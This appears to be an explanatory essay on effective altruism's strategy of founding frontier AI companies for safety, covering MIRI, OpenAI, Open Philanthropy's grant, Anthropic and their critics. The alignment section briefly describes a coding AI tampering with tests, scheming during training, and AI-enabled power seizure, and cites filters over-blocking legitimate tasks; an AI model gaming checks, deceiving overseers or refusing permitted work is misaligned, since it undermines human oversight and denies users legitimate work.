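# Leading AI development in order to make it safe: effective altruism's company-building strategy and its critics

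## Background: effective altruism, AI risk and the frontier companies

Some people in and near effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good, have argued that people who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should build it themselves, because a careful company at the front of the field can protect humanity better than outsiders can. Critics reply that the technology will spread no matter who leads, so the leader won't have the control it promises. They also argue that trying to lead speeds up the race, corrupts the people who try, or gives a few of them power that nobody granted. Depending on who is right, either some of the people most worried about AI have spent years making it more dangerous, or cautious people do harm by not building it.

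### Effective altruism and its interest in AI

Effective altruism (EA) started with charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the founding idea as a kind of mathematics, in which people work out which causes save the most lives per dollar and then pay for those. Staff of Giving What We Can and of the careers adviser 80,000 Hours coined the name in 2012. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* divides the idea into using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with limited resources, and acting on the answer. According to the movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, anyone who applies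 its principles takes part, and tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries do.

According to the same introduction, insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries typically spend more than $1 million to save one. Figures like these drew people to effective altruism. With gaps that wide, the choice of problem can matter more than how hard anyone works on it. So effective altruists compare problems before they compare charities, and look for those that are large, that extra effort can reduce, and that few other people work on. This has led them to work on malaria, factory farming, pandemics and AI.

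AI ranks high on size because the leading companies aim to match or surpass human beings at every task, which could change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It also ranks high on neglect. *Effective altruism in depth* estimates that only a few thousand researchers work on keeping such systems true to human values, while hundreds of thousands or even millions work on making them more powerful. Coefficient Giving (2025), the main grantmaker associated with the movement, gives an economic reason for the imbalance: the rewards for more capable AI come quickly and go to the companies that build it, while the risks are uncertain and distant, and fall on other people.

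An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and they consider such a risk far more serious than ordinary disasters. If 100 billion people will live in the future provided humanity survives, then lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves, in expectation, 0.01 × 100 billion, or one billion lives, far more than any bednet programme could.

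Many people distrust this reasoning. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object that a large enough imagined future lets any speculative probability override every present concern, including human rights. They add that the probabilities come from polling experts about something without precedent, whereas the odds of a coin toss come from repeated trials. They are right that the probabilities are only judgments. But the case for worrying about AI risk does not depend on a vast future. A 1% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive now amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so anyone who puts the risk that high within a lifetime has reason to care about it even without counting future generations.

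Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, set up a team to examine the case for concern about AI and write it up so that outsiders could check it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls an early summary of the hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." In other words, transformative systems may arrive soon, far more powerful ones may follow quickly, the economic effects may be enormous, and the result may be a catastrophe. Many AI enthusiasts accept the first three hypotheses but reject the last. Carlsmith, who came to lead the team, left for Anthropic in late 2025. Nolan and Forlini report that many effective altruists have gone to work at the top AI companies, often on safety. They also describe how "effective altruism" became a term of abuse in Washington. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not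 effective altruism".

### The dangers, and the alignment problem

The fear most closely tied to this circle is loss of control, which stems from how companies build AI. Developers train a modern system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They begin with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training software runs huge amounts of text through the network and gradually adjusts the numbers until the network predicts the next word well. Later rounds of training strengthen whatever behaviour earns a high score from human raters or an automatic check.

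The alignment problem is the problem of getting AI systems to act on human intentions and values, including when the systems become as capable as people or more so. Training produces a system that scores well on some measure, but the system may not do what its developers wanted. If they reward a coding system each time its program passes a set of tests, it may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests. The problem gets harder as systems become more capable, because their work is harder to check. A teacher can mark a school essay, but few people can check a million lines of code, so the score becomes a worse guide to whether the system did what people wanted. A system that can tell when it is in training might also behave well only for as long as that serves some other goal, which researchers call scheming. *Effective altruism in depth* compares people in the worst case to chimpanzees,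 which have little say over their own future.

Even if alignment were solved, AI could still be misused, because a system that faithfully does what its user wants would also help a user who wants to break into a power grid or engineer a disease. Developers try to prevent this with classifiers, filters that screen requests and answers. However, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that these filters sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which lowers the strongest models' scores.

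Another worry is that AI could concentrate power. Past rulers needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could all refuse to cooperate. A small group in control of sufficiently capable AI might need far fewer of them. Carlsmith's old team also studied this, in work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a few people could use AI to seize control of a state.

### What a frontier model takes

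A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier company is a company that can build one. Few companies can, mainly because compute is so expensive. Compute is computing power, which comes from very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost.

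Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale shows that it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, 2026). Tully puts compute for the second quarter alone at $5.6 billion. The company has also signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, and it must pay about 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz (2026) puts its compute commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion. Philanthropy does not reach this scale. By November 2025, Coefficient Giving had helped its founding donors give a little over $4 billion across all causes, less than Anthropic's compute cost for the second quarter of 2026.

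Compute also matters after training, because a model generally does better when it can work longer on a problem. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 on its general index at the lowest effort setting and 58 at the highest, which cost ten times as much per task.

Data and staff are the other scarce inputs. The first stage of training uses web pages and books, but later stages need specialists to write problems that are hard enough for a model to learn from and have answers someone can check. Kan and colleagues worked with 14 specialised data suppliers to produce 206 tasks for a test, and training needs far more. Few researchers and engineers can do this work, and those who can are rich. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted that a listing could let some of the company's employees sell the shares they had earned.

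### Closed and open weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers. A closed model is one whose developer keeps that file on servers it controls and sells access to it. The developer can watch for abuse, refuse requests, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can then run it on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither recall it nor control its use. Users still need the chips to run it, which is a substantial requirement for the largest models. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source in the full sense, because the developer may keep the training data and code private.

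### The organisations

- OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, in the biggest share offering ever according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported a value that briefly passed $2 trillion.
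- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in AI for its open-weight Llama models and now competes with a family called Muse.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. SpaceX now owns it, and Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, uses its new name.
- DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen) are the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models.
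- Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, makes grants. It grew, as GiveWell (2017) explains, from a partnership between that charity evaluator and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has funded AI safety since 2015, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community itself among its causes.

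### Who leads in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI lead AI development, and Google is close enough to pass them on some measures. Which of the three comes first depends on the test, as the rankings from the second half of November show.

| Ranking | What it measures | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) |
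| GDPx | Very hard specialist tasks, such as chip design and finance | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| Arena, text | Users' votes between rival answers | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) |
| Arena, agents | Tasks that a model carries out over many steps | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) |

The index order comes from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), where Google's newest model is third, with 61 points. The gap is wider on GDPx, where Kan and colleagues scored GPT-6.2 Astra at 19.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 16.4%, and the best model from any other company, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 10.9%. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Google's models took the first three places for text on Arena, but users' votes on everyday requests reward different things from a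 chip-design problem. Kan and colleagues suspect that popular opinion of models tracks how pleasant they are to work with. The harder tests are probably the better guide to raw ability.

First place also changes hands quickly. On 27 October Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first in its index. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google first, with a model available only to selected users. By 17 November Anthropic was back in first place and OpenAI had moved up to second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Rankings can also differ by subject, even within a single generation of models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found OpenAI's previous flagship slightly ahead of Anthropic's overall but behind it on software.

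Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers trail overall, but some of them lead on individual tests. When Artificial Analysis launched the current version of its index in October, Meta and Moonshot were among five companies that each led at least one of the nine tests. The strongest Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 against the leader's 58. Artificial Analysis counted it as an open-weight model, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The best models that anyone could download, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32.

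## Where the strategy came from, and how far it is effective altruism's

The plan to make AI safe by building it first is older than effective altruism. In July 2000, nine years before Giving What We Can began, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute stated its purpose on its tax forms until 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky went further in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, writing that the institute would design and teach the "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design, which would become the first AI beyond human level.

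MIRI's founders at first wanted AI sooner. MIRI dates Yudkowsky's recognition of the alignment problem to 2000–2003. He took the problem as a reason to build a safe AI first rather than to stop. Political movements take a lifetime and mostly come to nothing, he wrote, whereas a "local" strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place. He argued that a hundred million dollars is hard to raise, but easier to get than global political change. The strategy now costs far more, with Anthropic's infrastructure contracts alone totaling $630 billion.

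People who were there disagree about how firmly MIRI held to the plan. Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, wrote in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that Yudkowsky usually expected MIRI, or something equivalent to it, to build the friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less confident, and when the two rewrote the bylaws that year they compromised on a mission of making sure that smarter-than-human AI had a positive impact, which included building one only "as necessary". Wei Dai, in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that MIRI did mean to build a world-altering AI, and that this was a bad plan even given what people knew at the time. One of his opponents, who spent years among MIRI's researchers, remembers MIRI trying to make technical progress, build up a research field and improve the judgement of key decision-makers. The bylaws are consistent with both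 accounts, since they allowed MIRI to build an AI later while its staff worked on theory. MIRI now takes the opposite position and wants all development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to stop until someone solves alignment.

Effective altruists had joined the discussion by October 2013, when Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser debated MIRI's strategy with three people whom MIRI (2014) described as "additional members of the effective altruism community". They included Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who went on to direct money to OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist, who went on to run Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Muehlhauser says he turned to technical work partly because of the need to start making progress "since no one else will".

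The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these ideas their most influential form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological superiority to dominate the world, so how carefully it acted could determine everyone's future. Bostrom feared that rivals in a race would cut corners on safety. He favoured collaboration and did not tell his readers to found companies. But a reader who believed that the first builder would dominate the world, and who distrusted whoever was ahead, could easily conclude that someone else had to build superintelligence first.

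### DeepMind, and OpenAI as the answer to it

In 2014 AI development was led by DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Hassabis has said he always imagined that, close to superintelligence, the best course might be to pause and analyse the systems in minute detail, which only a leader could do. The company raised early money from Yudkowsky's circle. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, recounts that its first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to the Singularity Institute and met one of DeepMind's founders at an institute event. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gave to the institute, invested early too. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board to oversee the technology. Google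 never announced the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether it provided any oversight.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces emails that Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk in 2015. On 25 May Altman wrote that almost definitely nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he suggested five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz. The five would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" when that was not obvious. In another email, which OpenAI has since published, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent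 to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

Musk's worry was more personal. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote in February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch. He described the company as having a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His remedy was to spread the technology. In drafts of the launch announcement, the founders wrote of spreading AI as broadly as possible, so that no one person or company would hold all the power.

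Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, objected within days. He argued that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because many roughly equal systems then keep one another in check. He thought it was dangerous in a "hard takeoff", where a system goes very quickly from below human ability to far above it, because someone will always take a careless shortcut and openness gives that person the means. A correspondent sent Musk the essay in January 2016, and Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, that the "Open" meant everyone should share in the benefits, and that publishing everything helped recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". Within a month of launching OpenAI, its founders had privately accepted that they would one day keep the science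 to themselves.

They also came to distrust one another. In 2017 Musk sought control of a planned for-profit arm. In an email published by Tech Emails, a site that posts court records, his colleagues told him they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). For the same reason, they wrote, it would be a mistake to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

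OpenAI made the strategy official in its 2018 Charter, which said the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The Charter also tried to address the danger of a race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Such a promise can end a race between companies that trust each other, but it does much less when each company was founded by people who did not trust the last one. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

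Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone. Euronews (2026) pointed out that these newer principles contain no promise to step aside. The Charter, which includes that promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017, effective altruism's main funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, in three yearly payments of $10 million, as it explained in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). It took no equity. Karnofsky, by then its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had replied with this proposal.

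Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for its grant to OpenAI depended on the partnership, especially the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety. It was looking for organisations outside universities and government that aimed to develop transformative AI, advanced the state of the art and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It expected safety work inside such an organisation to make the subject respectable and open up careers in it. It also disclosed that it had doubted OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but that OpenAI's later statements about keeping some technologies private had reassured it.

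The grant was far larger than any other Open Philanthropy had made in AI risk. Open Philanthropy defended the size by arguing that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. That forecast was right. But Open Philanthropy made the grant in the hope of influencing OpenAI, and OpenAI's importance doesn't show that anyone succeeded in doing so.

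Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which organisations led the field, and at least two of them worked for the organisation that got the money. The judgement was reasonable, and many people outside the circle would have made it too. Still, very few people were involved in the decision by a donor that feared AI to fund more of its development.

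Ben Hoffman, a former housemate of Christiano's, attacked the grant within weeks in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that if OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence, competition from a second strong laboratory would cost DeepMind the comfortable lead that would have let it check its work. Each laboratory would have a reason to hurry in case the other got there first, and published results would help less careful groups catch up. If the research led nowhere near superintelligence, OpenAI would draw money, talent and attention away from those working on alignment directly. Hoffman noted that the grant exceeded Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI and three other safety organisations combined. He thought the second case more likely, which now looks like a mistake, but his argument covered both.

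Hoffman's readers had good replies. One pointed out that DeepMind had never been alone in the field, since Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups before OpenAI existed. Another thought that DeepMind's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had done far more than OpenAI to start a race, especially in Asia. Others said that people worried about safety had already changed OpenAI from within, and that "open" no longer meant much there. Hoffman called this strategic ambiguity. He argued that if a company makes public promises that experts consider harmful, the experts should object to the promises rather than count on insiders to break them.

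Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, also argued that if OpenAI barely needed the $30 million, which was about 3% of the $1 billion its backers had pledged, it must have wanted the endorsement. Later donors would take the grant as a sign that effective altruists approved. A reader replied that pledges are not cash, and that $30 million might matter more than it seemed. Later reporting supports her. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, so Open Philanthropy supplied roughly a fifth of the total. But Hoffman had already replied that if the money was substantial, it had substantially enlarged an organisation he thought dangerous.

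The board seat's effect, if any, is much harder to establish. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* recalls Altman's invitation as friendly, with no hard feelings if Open Philanthropy declined, and adds that a board member's influence is generally difficult to show. Open Philanthropy had listed "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" among the things it would look for, so critics can reasonably ask for examples, though its defenders can fairly answer that a good director's work is often invisible.

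### Anthropic and its first investors

In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers and managers, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic after falling out with OpenAI's leadership. They said they wanted a company that put safety first. According to Landau-Taylor, Karnofsky, by then Daniela's husband, left OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest, and his former employee Helen Toner took the seat.

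Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first round. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had made him the second-largest donor in effective altruism, invested later. FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares, which made up most of the $580 million in funding that Anthropic announced in 2022. FTX collapsed later that year, and Bankman-Fried was arrested for fraud.

Tallinn has since answered critics who ask why he invests in AI when he fears it. He writes that his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that Anthropic would have existed without him, perhaps at a better valuation, because well-known founders have no trouble raising money. He also argues that his wealth, and so his giving, grows in exactly the futures where AI moves fast and the giving is most needed. He thinks the founders chose investors like him to keep venture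 capitalists' desire for profit from heavily influencing the early strategy. He says he hesitated because investing might signal approval, and discussed this at the time with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, but he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

This defence is candid, but it has the weakness Hoffman identified in 2017. The easier Tallinn's money was to replace, the more his contribution lay in lending his name. Tallinn thinks it plausible that "aligned" investors helped Anthropic recruit at the start, though he is unsure. Wei Dai also had the chance to invest but declined, mainly because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he believed raised the risk. He also expected that owning shares would bias his thinking.

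Moskovitz's motives are less well documented. One member of the LessWrong forum reports that Moskovitz believed Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Some Anthropic employees told the same member that this had been a priority for a time but never a commitment. If the report is accurate, one of the company's first investors thought he was backing a more cautious plan than the company believed it had promised.

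### Distrust as a founding motive

By 2021, distrust of existing AI developers had twice led people to found a new lab. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google and DeepMind with AGI, and Anthropic's founders did not trust OpenAI's leaders. The pattern continued with Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. OpenAI's co-founders wrote in a post quoted by Fortune that he "told us we would fail, started a competitor, and then sued us". Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, left the following year, and founded Safe Superintelligence. The company promised to avoid the commercial pressure its rivals face by releasing no product before it had built a safe superintelligence.

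Ambition, money and personal quarrels all contributed to these departures, but the argument also made them easier. Anyone who accepts that someone will build AGI anyway, and that the leader's character matters enormously, has a reason to start another company once they lose faith in the current leader. Others who lose faith in the new company's founders can use the same reasoning to start yet another. Hassabis's pause depended on a comfortable lead, which every new company at the frontier makes harder to keep.

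### Is it effective altruism's strategy?

The best evidence for attributing the strategy to effective altruism is that its donors gave OpenAI perhaps a fifth of what it raised as a nonprofit and supplied much of Anthropic's early capital. They also supplied people. Karnofsky and Toner sat on OpenAI's board, and Carlsmith and Karnofsky both went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic.

Career advice strengthened the movement's ties to AI companies. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a text accompanying an 80,000 Hours interview, credits the movement's arguments about AI with motivating millions of dollars in donations and many career changes. According to Landau-Taylor, the movement's leaders invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at its conferences from 2015, and the practice became contentious only in 2022. 80,000 Hours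 still advertises jobs at Anthropic. A reader who checked found that most of the jobs it links to have some connection with safety or alignment, though he named one exception, a fine-tuning job that he said would help mainly by making Anthropic more powerful.

On the other hand, the idea came from Yudkowsky before the movement existed, and Musk and Altman, who put it into practice at OpenAI, were not effective altruists. Anthropic's leaders disown the label. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it rather outdated. This is a little hard to take at face value, given her marriage, her brother's involvement with MIRI in 2013 and the company's first investors. But people can leave a movement, and a company with thousands of employees and public shareholders does not belong to effective altruism just because its founders had friends there.

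Some of the strategy's fiercest opponents, including Hoffman, Wei Dai and MIRI, also come from in or near the movement. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* disputed the reasons Scott Alexander had reported for leaving the companies alone, chiefly that pressure would hold back the most careful ones and let reckless ones win. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj wonders whether being right about AI led effective altruists to help build it. Ben Garfinkel, the researcher in that 80,000 Hours interview, supported more work on AI safety but wanted much better analysis of the arguments before he would tell people to switch careers because of them.

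Effective altruism had no way to adopt the strategy as a movement, because it has no membership vote and no body that decides for everyone who applies its principles. A few donors and advisers with unusual influence backed the strategy, many younger people followed their advice, and others in the same circle protested. The phrase "effective altruism's strategy" is fair shorthand for who paid and who recruited in the early years, but it is wrong as a description of what effective altruists believe.

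In 2026 the distinction disappeared from American politics. Nolan and Forlini report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission", and that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called its ideology "dangerous". The movement is an easy target. In a 2024 survey, 70% of its members leaned left, three-quarters were white, and their average age was about 32. Nolan and Forlini see the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

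These officials accuse effective altruists of trying to slow AI down, while Landau-Taylor accuses much the same people of having sped it up. Both charges have some basis, because people called effective altruists have founded AI companies, funded them, and campaigned to stop them. The public does not seem to have sided with the administration. In a *Politico* poll during the campaign against the movement, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

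## The argument step by step, and four things "control" can mean

People who defend building frontier AI for the sake of safety rarely set out the whole case in one place. Pieced together from what they have written, it runs like this:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
2. How dangerous it is depends on who builds it and how.
3. A company at the frontier has influence that outsiders lack.
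4. A careful company can reach the frontier and stay there without adding more danger than it removes.
5. So careful people should build such a company.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the four premises. If they are true, the company does more good than harm, but its founders might still do more good elsewhere with the same talent and money. Hoffman raised a similar concern in 2017, that OpenAI would draw people away from alignment research. Defenders therefore also have to believe that those people couldn't help as much by doing something else.

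### The premises

Altman made the first claim to Musk in 2015. Anthropic has made it too, arguing that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted that passage to mock it, and Nate Soares of MIRI calls this argument an excuse. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Soares says he is not sure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than a competitor. But he argues that anyone who does so also has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

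In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. His case therefore rests on more than inevitability, and he would keep most of his reasons for building AI even if the world could stop, whereas a reluctant builder would lose the main one.

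On the second premise, Amodei objects to people who picture AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with the odds fixed in advance. He thinks developers largely set the odds through how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. How far he is right depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early public statement of its strategy, describes three possibilities without guessing which is true. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely enough, and Anthropic admits that its own work would then matter much less. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a lot of research can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly smarter than people, so nobody should build one, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and warn people.

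A careful builder makes the most difference in the intermediate case. But Anthropic itself warned that the pessimistic case might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so a company that plans to learn by building could find out too late which case it is in.

In *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, Raemon (2025) tried to quantify this disagreement after years of arguing with Anthropic employees. He thinks it at least 60% likely that aligning superintelligence is really hard, and argues that even a 15% chance that it requires a pause of 10 to 30 years would make it crazy to race. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, agreed that this figure mattered a lot but put it at about 5%. Another researcher replied that even 50% would not change the strategy, since one well-run year of pause might cut the risk from about 40% to 20%, and a year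 is far easier to get than twenty. Those figures were very rough guesses. If the reply is right, whether anyone will be able to pause for a year matters more than how hard alignment is.

The claim that frontier companies have special influence was at first largely about research. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge a question that is too hard to check directly. Anthropic also argued that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it. The first chapter of *The Checklist*, a safety plan written from inside Anthropic, has a section headed "Not Missing the Boat on Capabilities". In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities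 to make AI safer*, Karnofsky says safety research now offers many concrete projects with clear goals, where it used to be mostly theory.

None of this requires a company to be in first place. In 2023, Anthropic worried that careful researchers would be stuck with systems "far behind the frontier", but it also tried not to push the public frontier forward. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, and it began to release the model only when other public models had narrowed the gap. It left most of its capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up the field.

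Karnofsky relied on the same restraint when he made the case for a successful and careful AI company in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. (He disclosed that his wife owned significant shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) He argued that such a company would not have to speed things up much, as long as it released nothing more advanced than other companies already had, and he thought it could still make big profits.

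By December 2026 Anthropic was releasing models that topped the rankings, which a company following Karnofsky's rule could not do. Premise 4, that the company removes more danger than it adds, now needs a different defence. Amodei concedes "a real tension", because a leader can do more to pull other companies upward but also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this, but that its record still supports the strategy. In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, his notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak had complained that the statement didn't mention incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all have strong ones to go faster. He also asked why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei answers that question in his essay, but says much less in response to the complaint about incentives.

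### Why good conduct is not enough

If other companies will build powerful AI anyway, a careful company cannot make the world safe just by making its own models safe. Suppose two careless companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that both avoid it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the total risk is 19%. If careful founders add a third company with an independent 2% risk, the chance that all three avoid catastrophe is 0.81 × 0.98, or about 0.794, and the total risk rises to about 20.6%.

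The newcomer can lower the total risk by taking the place of a careless company, which here would bring it down to 11.8%, or by changing how the others behave. If it gets each of them from 10% down to 8%, the total falls to 17.1%. If it gets them only to about 9.1%, it adds no net risk. If its arrival makes them hurry, it also has to offset the risk that creates. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why defenders of the strategy talk so much about influence, and why it matters what they mean by it.

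### Four kinds of control

| Kind of control | What the company can do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A voice in policy | Press governments for better rules | Standing with officials, and the will to use it for safety |
| An example | Get rivals to adopt its practices | Rivals who compete with it for staff, customers or reputation |
| A lead to spend | Slow down and work on safety before rivals catch up | Time ahead of the nearest rival, and a way to tell when to use it |
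| Dominance | Stop everyone else from building dangerous AI | Overwhelming superiority, and an AI it can trust with the job |

A hard case that distinguishes these meanings of "control" is a careful company that ranks second. Its lead is zero, since the leader can already do everything the careful company can. This case is plausible, because Anthropic was behind Google in Artificial Analysis's index for up to three weeks in autumn 2026, though such rankings leave out anything companies have not released.

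The second-placed company would keep its **voice in policy**. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) opposes that strategy but grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. A company in second place can have plenty of customers, and a company need not even be second to have a voice. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Meta and xAI trailed the leaders, and Nvidia is best known for making chips.

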